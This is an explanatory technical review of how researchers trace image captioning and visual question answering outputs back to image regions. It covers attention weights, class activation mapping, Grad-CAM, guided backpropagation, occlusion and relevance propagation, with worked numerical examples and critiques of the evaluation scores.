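# Which image regions captioning and visual question answering models rely on, and whether models without attention find them

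## What does it mean to locate the evidence behind a caption or an answer?

Image captioning means writing a sentence that describes a picture, and visual question answering (VQA) means answering a free-form question about one. Neural networks have done both since the mid-2010s, and for nearly as long, researchers have tried to work out which parts of the picture a given caption or answer depends on. They usually produce a region map, a grid of scores over the image that shows how much each place matters to one output of the model.

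A model's answers alone don't show which parts of an image it used. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people blurred images and had them sharpen the parts that would help answer a question. For one image, people sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and racket when asked "Which game is being played?" A model that answers both questions correctly might have used the same regions. It might also have used the whole image both times, or have picked the most common answer to questions that begin "What type" and barely used the image.

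Selvaraju (2016) claimed that VQA networks with no attention mechanism are "surprisingly good at localizing" the regions behind their answers. Much of the interest in the subject goes back to this claim, made in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, a way of computing region maps from gradients. Judging the claim requires a clear idea of what such a network has and lacks, and of what would count as localising.

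### How the models take in an image

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which together form a coarse grid with a vector of numbers for each patch of the picture. Further layers then mix all the cells of the grid into one vector for the whole image. Early captioning systems handed that single vector to a recurrent language model, usually an LSTM, which writes one word at a time and carries a running summary (the hidden state) from each word to the next. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, trained a system of this sort to maximise the likelihood of the human-written sentence $S$ given the image $I$:

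$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_t \log p(S_t \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

This objective has no term for image locations. The model receives the image vector once, before the first word, and has to draw the visual content for every later word from the hidden state. Neuraltalk2, one of the captioners in Selvaraju's experiments, works the same way.

Early VQA systems treated the task as classification. One network turned the image into a vector, another turned the question into a vector, a fusion step combined the two, and a classifier picked one of about 1,000 common answers. In the VQA model that Selvaraju examined, both vectors have 1,024 entries and the fusion step multiplies them entry by entry.

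There is an even simpler design. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, put the question's word features $\mathbf{x}_w$ and the image features $\mathbf{x}_v$ side by side and applied a single linear layer, so that the scores of the answers are a plain sum:

$$r = \mathbf{M}_w \mathbf{x}_w + \mathbf{M}_v \mathbf{x}_v$$

In this model, the image contributes the same amount to a given answer whatever the question, and the question only adds its own contribution. Multiplying the image features by the question vector instead makes the image's contribution depend on the question. But this rescales features of the whole image, which no longer have a spatial grid.

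Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, kept the grid. They took their features from a convolutional layer, where each of the $L$ vectors $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_L$ still belongs to a part of the image. Before word $t$, a small network scores every location against the current hidden state $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the LSTM receives the weighted average:

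$$e_{ti} = f_{\mathrm{att}}(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

This is soft attention. The hidden state changes from word to word, so the weights do too, and most of the weight can be on a dog for one word and on a frisbee a few words later. VQA systems with soft attention use an encoding of the question in place of the hidden state. Overlaying the weights $\alpha_{ti}$ on the image gives a region map. But the model isn't given the right locations during training. Das and colleagues point out that the weights are an intermediate quantity that training adjusts to get the answers right, and that it is "simply fortuitous" that some of them make sense to people.

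An attention-free model has no layer that computes a weight for each image location from the text. Its image vector still contains information about the locations, including features of both the floor and the racket, and its output can depend more on one than on the other. But without weights to read off, anyone who wants a region map has to compute it separately, with gradients or by covering parts of the picture.

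Present-day systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take in an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. Each image token is a vector that stands for one patch of the image. *ReVA* (2026) follows a common pattern. An image encoder (CLIP) produces features, a small trained "bridge" converts them into tokens, and a language model (Qwen) answers from those tokens and the question. The bridge learns first, from captions of whole images, while CLIP and Qwen stay frozen. Only the last stage of training lightly adapts Qwen to answer questions. ReVA also has a less usual second bridge, which turns boxes from an object detector into extra region tokens. Unlike earlier systems, VLMs have no fixed list of answers and no separate fusion step. Each new token of the answer can draw on the image tokens through attention in every layer.

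VLMs have, if anything, too many sets of attention weights to serve as a map. A 2015 captioner had one set per word, whereas each layer of a VLM contains many attention heads, each with its own weights. The model used in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) has 96 heads in three layers and at least several hundred in the whole network.

### Three questions inside "where does the model look?"

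Locating the evidence behind a caption or an answer can mean finding where the attention weights fall, which regions the output depends on, or whether the model uses the regions a person would look at. These questions are easy to confuse because each can be answered with a region map, but the same model can produce a different map for each.

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to get, but they exist only in models that have attention, and things other than relevance shape them. In soft attention the weights for each word must sum to one, so the model has to distribute them over the image even for a word like "of". Xu and colleagues addressed this with a gate, a single number computed from the hidden state that scales the weighted average up or down. They also added a training penalty, $\lambda \sum_i (1 - \sum_t \alpha_{ti})^2$, which pushes every location towards the same total weight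 over the course of the caption. The penalty improved their captions, but it also means that some of the weight a location receives comes from the pressure to cover the image evenly.

A model's answer depends on a racket in the image if removing the racket would change the answer. A region map is usually called faithful to the extent that it shows this kind of dependence, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Measuring faithfulness requires an intervention, such as removing the racket, or at least an approximation to one.

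Attention heads can attend heavily to an image without the answer depending on that attention. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* took the 100 heads with the most attention on image tokens, masked their attention to the image, and computed a score from how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The score was -0.002, compared with an average of -0.001 for control heads from the same layers. A different set of heads, chosen by a discovery procedure, scored 0.125.

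Light attention is also hard to interpret. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) gives an example in which image patches receive 4.9% of the attention in a VLM's deep layers, and treats this as a sign that little there comes from the picture. That may be so, but a small share can still decide an answer. Zhou and colleagues' additive model illustrates this, although it has no attention. For "what are they doing", the question words alone favour "playing wii", with a score of 10.62. "Playing baseball" wins with 10.67, of which 8.66 comes from the words and 2.01 from the image. The image supplied less than a fifth of the winning score, but the answer would have been wrong without it.

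In a VLM, the intervention can act directly on the attention. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) cuts the connections from the answer to the image tokens, either from a chosen layer onwards or after the first $m$ answer tokens. This tests at what point in the answer, and how deep in the network, the answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image it depends on. The cut leaves attention between text tokens in place, so content that the question tokens took from the image earlier can still reach the answer. The paper uses a separate cut for the question tokens. A map of the attention from answer to image would not show this indirect route.

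Data on human attention show where people look, and a model can be right without relying on the same regions. These data also usually record which regions people looked at or chose to sharpen, which isn't quite the same as which regions they depended on. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) tested dependence in both people and models by covering about a third of each of 200 images with a soft-edged black mask, in three different positions. Sixty online workers, each seeing only one version of any image, described the masked images, and so did the models. Comparing these descriptions with descriptions of the intact images shows which regions the people and the models each relied on. Because both go through the same procedure, a difference between them can't come from comparing human gaze with a model's gradients.

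### Sufficient regions and necessary ones

An answer can depend on a region in two senses. Let $p(R)$ be the probability of the model's answer when only region $R$ is visible, and $p(I)$ its probability with the whole image. Region $R$ is sufficient if $p(R)$ is about as high as $p(I)$. It is necessary if $p(I \setminus R)$, the probability with $R$ removed, is well below $p(I)$.

A region can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the tennis photograph contains two players, each with a racket. Either player is sufficient to name the game, but neither is necessary, because the other would still be visible if one were removed. Covering one patch at a time could therefore suggest that no part of the image matters much, which is true of each patch but misleading about the whole image. When a question asks which of two cups is fuller,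 both cups are necessary and neither is sufficient. If the question gives the answer away, the empty region is sufficient and nothing in the image is necessary. This last case is common enough to matter. Zhou and colleagues note that a model given only the question's words gets close to 48% on the VQA benchmark, compared with 55.7% for their full model, and that their model's correct answer to "what is the color of sofa" comes mostly from the words.

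Das and colleagues raise the same problem for human maps. If the question is what animal is in the picture, a region containing the cat is sufficient, and so is any larger region around it. They consider it ill-posed to ask for the smallest sufficient set of pixels, since people still recognise the cat when random pixels of it are blacked out. So there is usually no single correct region map for an answer, and scoring a map against one "right" region involves choosing that region from several.

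### The scores

Rank correlation measures how far two maps agree in ordering the places of an image. Das and colleagues shrink both maps to a 14 × 14 grid, rank the 196 cells of each by value, and correlate the two rankings. A result of 1 means the same order, -1 means the reverse order, and unrelated maps score 0. They use ranks because a single "temperature" setting can make a model's attention weights more peaked or flatter without changing their order. Large areas of a human map can have the same value, so they break ties with tiny random noise and average over three trials. One weakness of the score is that all 196 cells count, so the order of the irrelevant background matters as much as the order of the places that people cared about. Another is that it rewards centre bias, the tendency of gaze and of photographed subjects to fall in the middle. An artificial map with only a central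 blob scores 0.458 against the human maps. Correlation with a human map measures resemblance to people, while correlation with a map made by covering patches measures agreement with the regions the model depends on.

The pointing test, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced for image classifiers, uses only a map's peak. For each object category present in an image, the test finds the highest point of that category's map and counts a hit if the point lies on an object of that category. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses. The paper widens each annotated object by a margin of 15 pixels because some of the maps it compares are only 7 pixels across on their shorter side. A map can pass without covering the object, and centre bias helps here too. Always pointing at the middle of the image scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC photographs and 27.7% on the more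 crowded COCO photographs, so a pointing score is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. Selvaraju applies the test to the words of captions and calls the object outlines "human attention", although annotators drew them around objects without using gaze data.

For a caption that describes one boxed part of an image, Selvaraju divides the map's mean value inside the box by its mean value outside. A uniform map scores 1.0, and a higher ratio means the map is more concentrated in the box. This baseline is easy to beat, since a blob in the centre will exceed 1.0 for any box in the middle of the image.

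The deletion test measures the model's behaviour, unlike scores that use object outlines or boxes. *RISE* (2018) defines a version for classifiers that removes pixels gradually, starting with those the map marks as most important, and plots the probability of the class as they are removed. A map scores well if the probability drops sharply early on, which gives a small area under the curve. The companion test, insertion, adds the marked pixels step by step, and a map scores well if the probability rises quickly. Deletion is closer to a test of necessity and insertion to a test of sufficiency, so a map can do well on one and poorly on the other.

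The usual test for a VLM, a blunter one, is to remove the marked region and see whether the answer changes. This needs a control, because removing any part of an image may change the answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) removes a random region of the same size for comparison. On questions about text in photographs, with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the region marked by its own method changed the answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the random region, which is what a map with no information would have scored.

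## How is an answer traced back to image regions?

The classifier at the end of an early VQA model gives each candidate answer a score. To trace an answer $a$ back to the image, a researcher takes its score $y^a$ and works out which regions raise it. This also works for answers the model didn't give. If the model answered "red", the researcher can still find the regions that raise the score of "yellow".

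"Score" usually means the number that goes into the softmax, not the probability that comes out. Because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one, the probability of "red" can rise merely because something in the picture lowered the score of "yellow". Researchers have used both quantities, even on the same VQA model. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the raw score, while Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, start from the probability $p^a$. The gradient of the probability is

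$$\nabla p^a = p^a\Big(\nabla y^a - \sum_b p^b\,\nabla y^b\Big)$$

so a region counts for "red" only as far as it raises "red" by more than the average over all the answers, weighted by their probabilities. When the model is almost certain of its answer, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel and the gradient is close to zero everywhere.

### Class activation mapping

In one kind of network, the score splits exactly into contributions from each location. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that apply global average pooling to the last convolutional layer, which means replacing each feature map with its average over all locations. A single linear layer then turns these averages into scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid,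 and let $w^a_k$ be the learned weight that connects feature map $k$ to answer $a$. Then

$$y^a = \sum_k w^a_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^a_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The network computes the first form, in which the averaging removes the locations before the weights come in. The second form has the same terms in a different order, and its inner sum gives one number for every cell:

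$$M^a_{ij} = \sum_k w^a_k A^k_{ij}$$

This grid is the class activation map, and its average is the score. A linear layer would normally also add a constant, but Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set it to zero and found little or no effect on accuracy. Setting all the features in cell $(i,j)$ to zero would lower the score by exactly $M^a_{ij}/Z$.

The split is exact for cells of the feature maps but not for patches of the photograph, because each cell's features depend on an area of the photograph larger than the cell. Painting over one patch would therefore also change the features of neighbouring cells.

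Each answer has its own weights, so the same feature maps give a different region map for each answer. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

The drawback is that the method allows only one linear layer between the pooled feature maps and the scores. AlexNet and VGG, two standard image classifiers of the time, have several fully connected layers there. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer and the pooling step, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. The error rate of VGG's first guess rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

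They also removed some late layers from a third network, GoogLeNet, to get a 14 × 14 grid instead of a 7 × 7 one. It became worse at naming objects (35.0% error, up from 31.9%) but better at naming an object and drawing a box around it (56.4% error, down from 60.1%). Redesigning a model to make it easier to explain may therefore make it a weaker classifier than the original.

Class activation mapping also works for the simplest kind of VQA model. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues put their pooled features into the additive baseline described earlier. The model scored 55.89% on the VQA benchmark, and in the examples they show, the maps highlight regions relevant to the predicted answers. But the image's contribution in that baseline doesn't depend on the question, so the question affects the map only by changing which answer is predicted. For a given photograph, the map for "red" is the same whether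 the question is about the car or the hydrant. A plausible map for "red" therefore shows that the model's image features can locate red things, but not that the model connected them with the object in the question.

### Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping can't be applied to the VQA model that Selvaraju and Goyal both examined, because no single weight connects a feature map to an answer. The model has a fully connected layer before the multiplication of the image and question vectors, and a multi-layer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) after it.

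Selvaraju and colleagues use gradients in place of the missing weights. They run the image and the question through the network once. They then set the gradient to 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for all the others, and propagate it back as far as the last convolutional layer. This gives, for every cell of every feature map, the rate at which the score changes with the value in that cell. Averaging over the cells gives one weight per feature map:

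$$\alpha^a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^a}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The region map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^a_k A^k\Big)$$

Soft attention also uses $\alpha$ for its weights, but it has a weight for each location, while Grad-CAM has one for each feature map. All of Grad-CAM's information about location comes from the feature maps themselves. The researcher computes the Grad-CAM weights after the model has answered, so they play no part in producing the answer.

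A grid of four cells is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that one feature map responds to red surfaces and another to yellow ones:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the gradients of the score for "red" with respect to the four cells of $A^1$ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average is 0.5, so $\alpha^{\text{red}}_1 = 0.5$. Let the same calculation for $A^2$ give $-0.25$, because yellow surfaces count against "red". Then

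$$L^{\text{red}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \times 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.25 \times 2 \end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "yellow", let the weights be $-0.2$ and $0.6$:

$$L^{\text{yellow}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \times 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \times 2 \end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

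The highlighted cell moves from the top left to the bottom right, although the image and its feature maps stay the same.

Selvaraju and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a fire hydrant that is red at the bottom and has a yellow cap. When the question is what colour the hydrant is, the map for the answer "red" highlights the lower part, the map for "yellow" highlights the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. In the small grid, an answer with positive weights for both feature maps would likewise highlight both cells.

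Each Grad-CAM map is specific to an image, a question and an answer. The network processes the image and question the same way whichever answer is being explained, and only the starting point of the gradient changes, so a single run has as many maps as there are possible answers. A map therefore doesn't record where the model "looked" during that run. The paper's description of the model as concentrating on the cap "when forced to answer" yellow is a little misleading, because computing the map for yellow doesn't force the model to give that answer.

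The hydrant example is good evidence that the maps are specific to an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the question, because class activation mapping on the additive baseline could also put "red" on the red part and "yellow" on the cap without using the question. In the model that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the gradient passes back through the multiplication with the question vector, so the weights $\alpha^a_k$ for "red" can change when the question does. Testing whether they do requires comparing different questions about one image, with the answer held fixed.

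#### Why it reduces to class activation mapping

Grad-CAM gives the same weights as class activation mapping, up to a constant, wherever both are possible. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, each cell of feature map $k$ enters the score with the factor $w^a_k/Z$. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and averaging it changes nothing:

$$\frac{\partial y^a}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^a_k}{Z} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha^a_k = \frac{w^a_k}{Z}$$

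The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all feature maps, so rescaling the map for display removes it. The only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM discards negative values.

In other networks the weights are an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps. The gradient in these networks can differ from cell to cell, and averaging removes the differences. In the small grid, the gradient at the red surface was 0.8, but Grad-CAM used the average, 0.5.

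Averaging the gradients can even remove a feature map that the answer depends on. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each location, so for the question "What colour is the car on the left?", the model could learn to count red features on the left for the answer "red" and red features on the right against it. If the gradients are 1 in the left half of the grid and $-1$ in the right half, they average to zero, and the red feature map drops out of the region map. An ordinary network could behave this way, since questions about position call for it.

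#### The negative values

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to find the places that raise the score, and cells with negative values probably belong to other categories. They tested this choice on ImageNet images by drawing a box around the largest highlighted area and comparing it with a human-drawn box. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Other choices made less difference. Using the maximum gradient instead of the average gave 59.96%, and using the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error to 58.19%, although the maps looked slightly worse. They note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so this test can't show whether a map separates two classes. That separation matters for the hydrant, whose red and yellow parts touch.

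The negative values are also useful. Reversing the sign of the gradients before computing the map highlights the regions that lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation. For "red" in the small grid, the weights become $-0.5$ and $0.25$, and the map shows 0.5 in the yellow cell. Removing the contents of that cell should make the model more confident in "red".

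#### The last convolutional layer and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one as a compromise. Its features respond to things like object parts, and it still has a spatial grid, which the fully connected layers after it lack. Features in earlier layers respond to small local patterns. The paper's maps for "tiger cat" get steadily worse as the layer gets earlier, as one might expect when each feature map has only one weight. A feature map for stripes or edges responds on the cat, the dog and the fence behind them, and one weight can't emphasise the cat's edges over the fence's.

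Using the last layer loses detail. In AlexNet and VGG-16, its grid has about 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Published maps look smooth because software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which adds no information. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for outlining objects, the maps missed some very thin bicycles, probably because the grid was too coarse. A VQA question about a watch, a road sign or the number on a player's shirt can easily depend on something that takes up one or two cells.

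### Guided backpropagation

Carrying the gradient all the way back to the input gives a value for every pixel. Plain gradients tend to look noisy, and researchers have tried to get clearer pictures by changing how the gradient passes through the network's ReLU units. A ReLU passes on its input $h$ if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back only through units whose input was positive. The "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ignores the input and blocks the gradient if it is itself negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions and called the result guided backpropagation:

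$$G^{l} = [h^{l} > 0]\cdot[G^{l+1} > 0]\cdot G^{l+1}$$

Here $G^{l+1}$ is the gradient arriving from the layer above, $G^l$ is what the unit passes down, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. The rules give different results for four example units:

| Input to the ReLU | Gradient from above | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
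| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking the negative gradients removes the influence of neurons that lower the chosen output. The resulting pictures are much sharper and often show fur, eyes and outlines. But as Springenberg and colleagues note, the result is no longer a true gradient. Suppose a pixel feeds two units, and a small change in it raises the score by 0.6 through one and lowers it by 0.6 through the other. The true gradient is zero because the two effects cancel, but guided backpropagation blocks the negative path and gives 0.6.

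Goyal and colleagues treat the pixels with the largest values in their VQA maps as the most important, reasoning that small changes there would change the model's confidence most. That reasoning holds for a true gradient. They note that it applies to the question's words, because the language half of their model contains no ReLUs, but that the values for the image are only "gradient-based visualizations". Their comparison with human maps also uses absolute values, so a region that raises the probability of the answer can look the same as one that lowers it.

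Guided backpropagation also barely distinguishes between answers. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical in a photograph of a cat and a dog. When they showed crowd workers guided backpropagation maps for photographs containing two kinds of object, the workers correctly identified the object each map depicted 44.44% of the time. According to the workshop version of *Grad-CAM*, the workers chose between only those two objects, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Later tests with randomised weights raised further doubts over what guided backpropagation shows about a trained model.

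Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two methods into Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map. The result keeps the detail from guided backpropagation only in the region that Grad-CAM marks as relevant. With these maps, the workers were right 61.23% of the time, which is better than guessing.

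In the combined pictures, only the choice of region is specific to the answer. For "tiger cat", Guided Grad-CAM highlights the cat's stripes, and Selvaraju and colleagues take this to help explain why the network predicted that kind of cat. But the stripes come from the guided backpropagation map, which looks almost the same for "boxer", so the picture doesn't show that they affected the prediction, though they may well have. A better test would be to remove the stripes and see whether the score for "tiger cat" fell.

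### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of an image and measures how the model's output changes, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but the ball was visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

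Their other examples show that a strong internal response isn't evidence that the output depends on it. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of people with a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the people's faces, but it was covering the dog that lowered the probability of the correct class.

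Goyal and colleagues adapted the method to VQA. They divided the image into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, and ran the model on each altered image with the full question. If $I$ is the original image and $I_{ij}$ is the image with one cell covered, the occlusion map is

$$O_{ij} = p^a(I) - p^a(I_{ij})$$

where $a$ is the answer the model gave for the original image. They treated words in the same way, dropping one at a time and leaving the image alone. For a question about whether a picture showed a whole orange, the word that mattered most to the answer "no" was "whole". A single occlusion procedure can thus compare the effect of a word with that of a patch, which none of the region maps above does.

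Occlusion takes a lot of computation. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) describes it as a loop that runs the whole model once per mask. A 16 × 16 grid requires 256 runs plus one for the intact image, or about 353,000 runs for the 1,374 pairs of questions and images that Goyal and colleagues analysed. Moving the patch one pixel at a time over a 224 × 224 image would take 50,176 runs for a single map. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

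The size of the occluding patch also affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chose 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. They based this choice on how the maps look, so it doesn't establish which size best reflects what the model depends on.

The patch itself can also affect the model's output. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that to a network that reads handwritten digits, a grey square on the background may look like a 0 or part of an 8. Goyal and colleagues used the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, which is a reasonable neutral choice for most questions but less neutral for questions about colour, because "gray" is then a possible answer and each patch adds some evidence for it.

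A more basic weakness is redundant evidence, as with the two tennis players and their rackets. Suppose each racket adds 4 to the score of "tennis", and the only other answer is "baseball", with a score of 0. The probability of "tennis" is then

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+1} \approx 0.9997 \text{ with both rackets}, \qquad \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+1} \approx 0.982 \text{ with one}, \qquad \frac{1}{2} \text{ with neither}$$

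Covering either racket alone lowers the answer's probability by less than 0.02, so both look almost irrelevant on the map, but covering both lowers it by 0.5. Testing all pairs of cells in a 16 × 16 grid would reveal their combined effect, but it would take 32,640 runs per question and would fail if the image had a third racket.

Part of the problem in this example comes from measuring probability instead of the raw score. The raw score falls from 8 to 4 when one racket is covered, so an occlusion map based on raw scores would show both rackets clearly. But if a later layer keeps only the strongest racket response, covering one of two equally clear rackets leaves even the raw score unchanged. Grad-CAM would still highlight both, because the racket feature map has a positive weight and responds in both places. The averaging that caused trouble for the car on the left helps Grad-CAM here.

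Selvaraju and colleagues nevertheless judge the faithfulness of gradient maps by comparing them with occlusion maps. In a later version of the *Grad-CAM* paper, they report a rank correlation with occlusion maps of 0.60 for Grad-CAM on the VQA model and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. For an image classifier on PASCAL photographs, the correlations were 0.254 and 0.168, and multiplying the two maps together gave 0.261. Grad-CAM scores higher than guided backpropagation both times, but the comparison has the same blind spots as occlusion. A gradient map that correctly marked both rackets would score lower if the occlusion map missed them.

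## How is a caption traced back to image regions, and do captioning models without attention find what they name?

A VQA classifier gives one answer with one score, whereas a captioning model predicts each word in turn from the image and the words already written. Grad-CAM can therefore be applied to either the probability of the whole caption or the score of a single word, and the resulting maps can be quite different.

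### The map of a whole caption

Selvaraju and colleagues start from the log-probability of the whole caption and propagate its gradient back to the last convolutional layer. That log-probability is a sum with one term per word, so its gradient is also a sum over words, and so are Grad-CAM's weights, which are averages of gradients. Let $\alpha^t_k$ be the weight of feature map $k$ for word $t$ alone, and let $M^t = \sum_k \alpha^t_k A^k$ be that word's map before the ReLU. The map of the caption $S$ is then

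$$L^S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big(\sum_t \alpha^t_k\Big) A^k\Big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t M^t\Big)$$

Because the addition comes before the ReLU, positive values from one word can cancel negative values from another. Suppose a photograph shows a man, a pizza and a woman, and the caption mentions only the man and the pizza. With made-up values for the two nouns, the calculation might go like this:

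| | Man's region | Pizza's region | Woman's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "man" | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Map for "pizza" | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| After the ReLU | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

The woman is missing from the final map, although her region affects both words. Her region makes "man" less likely because "woman" competes with "man" for the same place in the sentence. A blank region in a whole-caption map can therefore mean that the region had no effect, that its effects cancelled out, or that it made the caption less likely.

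The map also doesn't show which word each region belongs to. *Image captioning with weakly-supervised attention penalty* (Li, Ebrahimpour and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "A man grins as he takes a doughnut from a plate", for which the whole-caption map highlights the man, the doughnut and the plate together.

Some words contribute much more to the sum than others. The gradient of a word's log-probability, like the gradient of a VQA answer's probability, shrinks as the probability approaches 1. The word's gradient contains the factor $1 - p^w$, where $p^w$ is the word's probability. This factor is 0.8 when the probability is 0.2, but only 0.01 when it is 0.99. A whole-caption map therefore mostly shows the evidence for words that the model gave low probabilities. If a captioner gives "fire" a low probability and then gives "hydrant" a probability near 1, the highlighting on the hydrant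 comes almost entirely from "fire".

### Maps for single words

Selvaraju computes a map for one word by treating the word, at its position in the sentence, like a VQA answer. A researcher can therefore also give the model a sentence that a person wrote and compute a map for each noun.

Li and colleagues got separate maps in another way. They extracted the nouns from each caption, matched them to object categories ("kitten" to "cat", for instance), and fine-tuned an image classifier to recognise those categories. They then applied Grad-CAM to the classifier's scores. This separates the man from the doughnut, but the maps show which regions the classifier depends on, not which regions the captioner depends on. That was good enough for their purpose, because they used the maps as training targets for a captioner's attention layer.

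Maps from the captioner itself have a different problem, because the captioner may have chosen a word mostly from the words before it. Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, ask whether a model writes "woman" because it recognised one or because "A woman" is a likely way to start a sentence.

A word map based on raw scores can be misleading. Suppose that "hydrant" leads the only other candidate word by 12 points, 8 of which come from the preceding word "fire" and 4 from the image. Covering the hydrant reduces the lead to 8, and the probability of "hydrant" falls from 0.99999 to 0.9997. The map would correctly highlight the hydrant, which supplies a third of the lead, even though the model would have written the word with the hydrant covered.

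Word maps also leave out the image's indirect effect through earlier words. They hold those words fixed, although the image may well have determined them. If the captioner wrote "fire" because of the hydrant in the image, and "fire" then led it to write "hydrant", the image affected the second word through the first. If the hydrant had been covered from the start, the caption might have been about something else entirely. A caption can therefore depend heavily on the image even when the map for a predictable word is weak.

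### Dividing the credit between the image and the earlier words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a word's score among the pixels and the earlier words, so a researcher can compare the two. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, adapted it to captioning models with attention. The method starts from the word's raw score and works backwards through the network. At each unit $j$, it splits the unit's relevance $R_j$ among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's total $z_j$:

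$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{y_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1 to a total of 4, and the unit has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive about 1.5, 1 and −0.5. A negative share means the input is evidence against the word. Convolutional layers use a variant of the rule based only on the positive contributions.

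Sun and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. They pass relevance through the weights to the image features and assign none to the calculation that set the weights. This simplifies the method but probably understates the role of the text, because the earlier words help determine the weights and receive no relevance for this.

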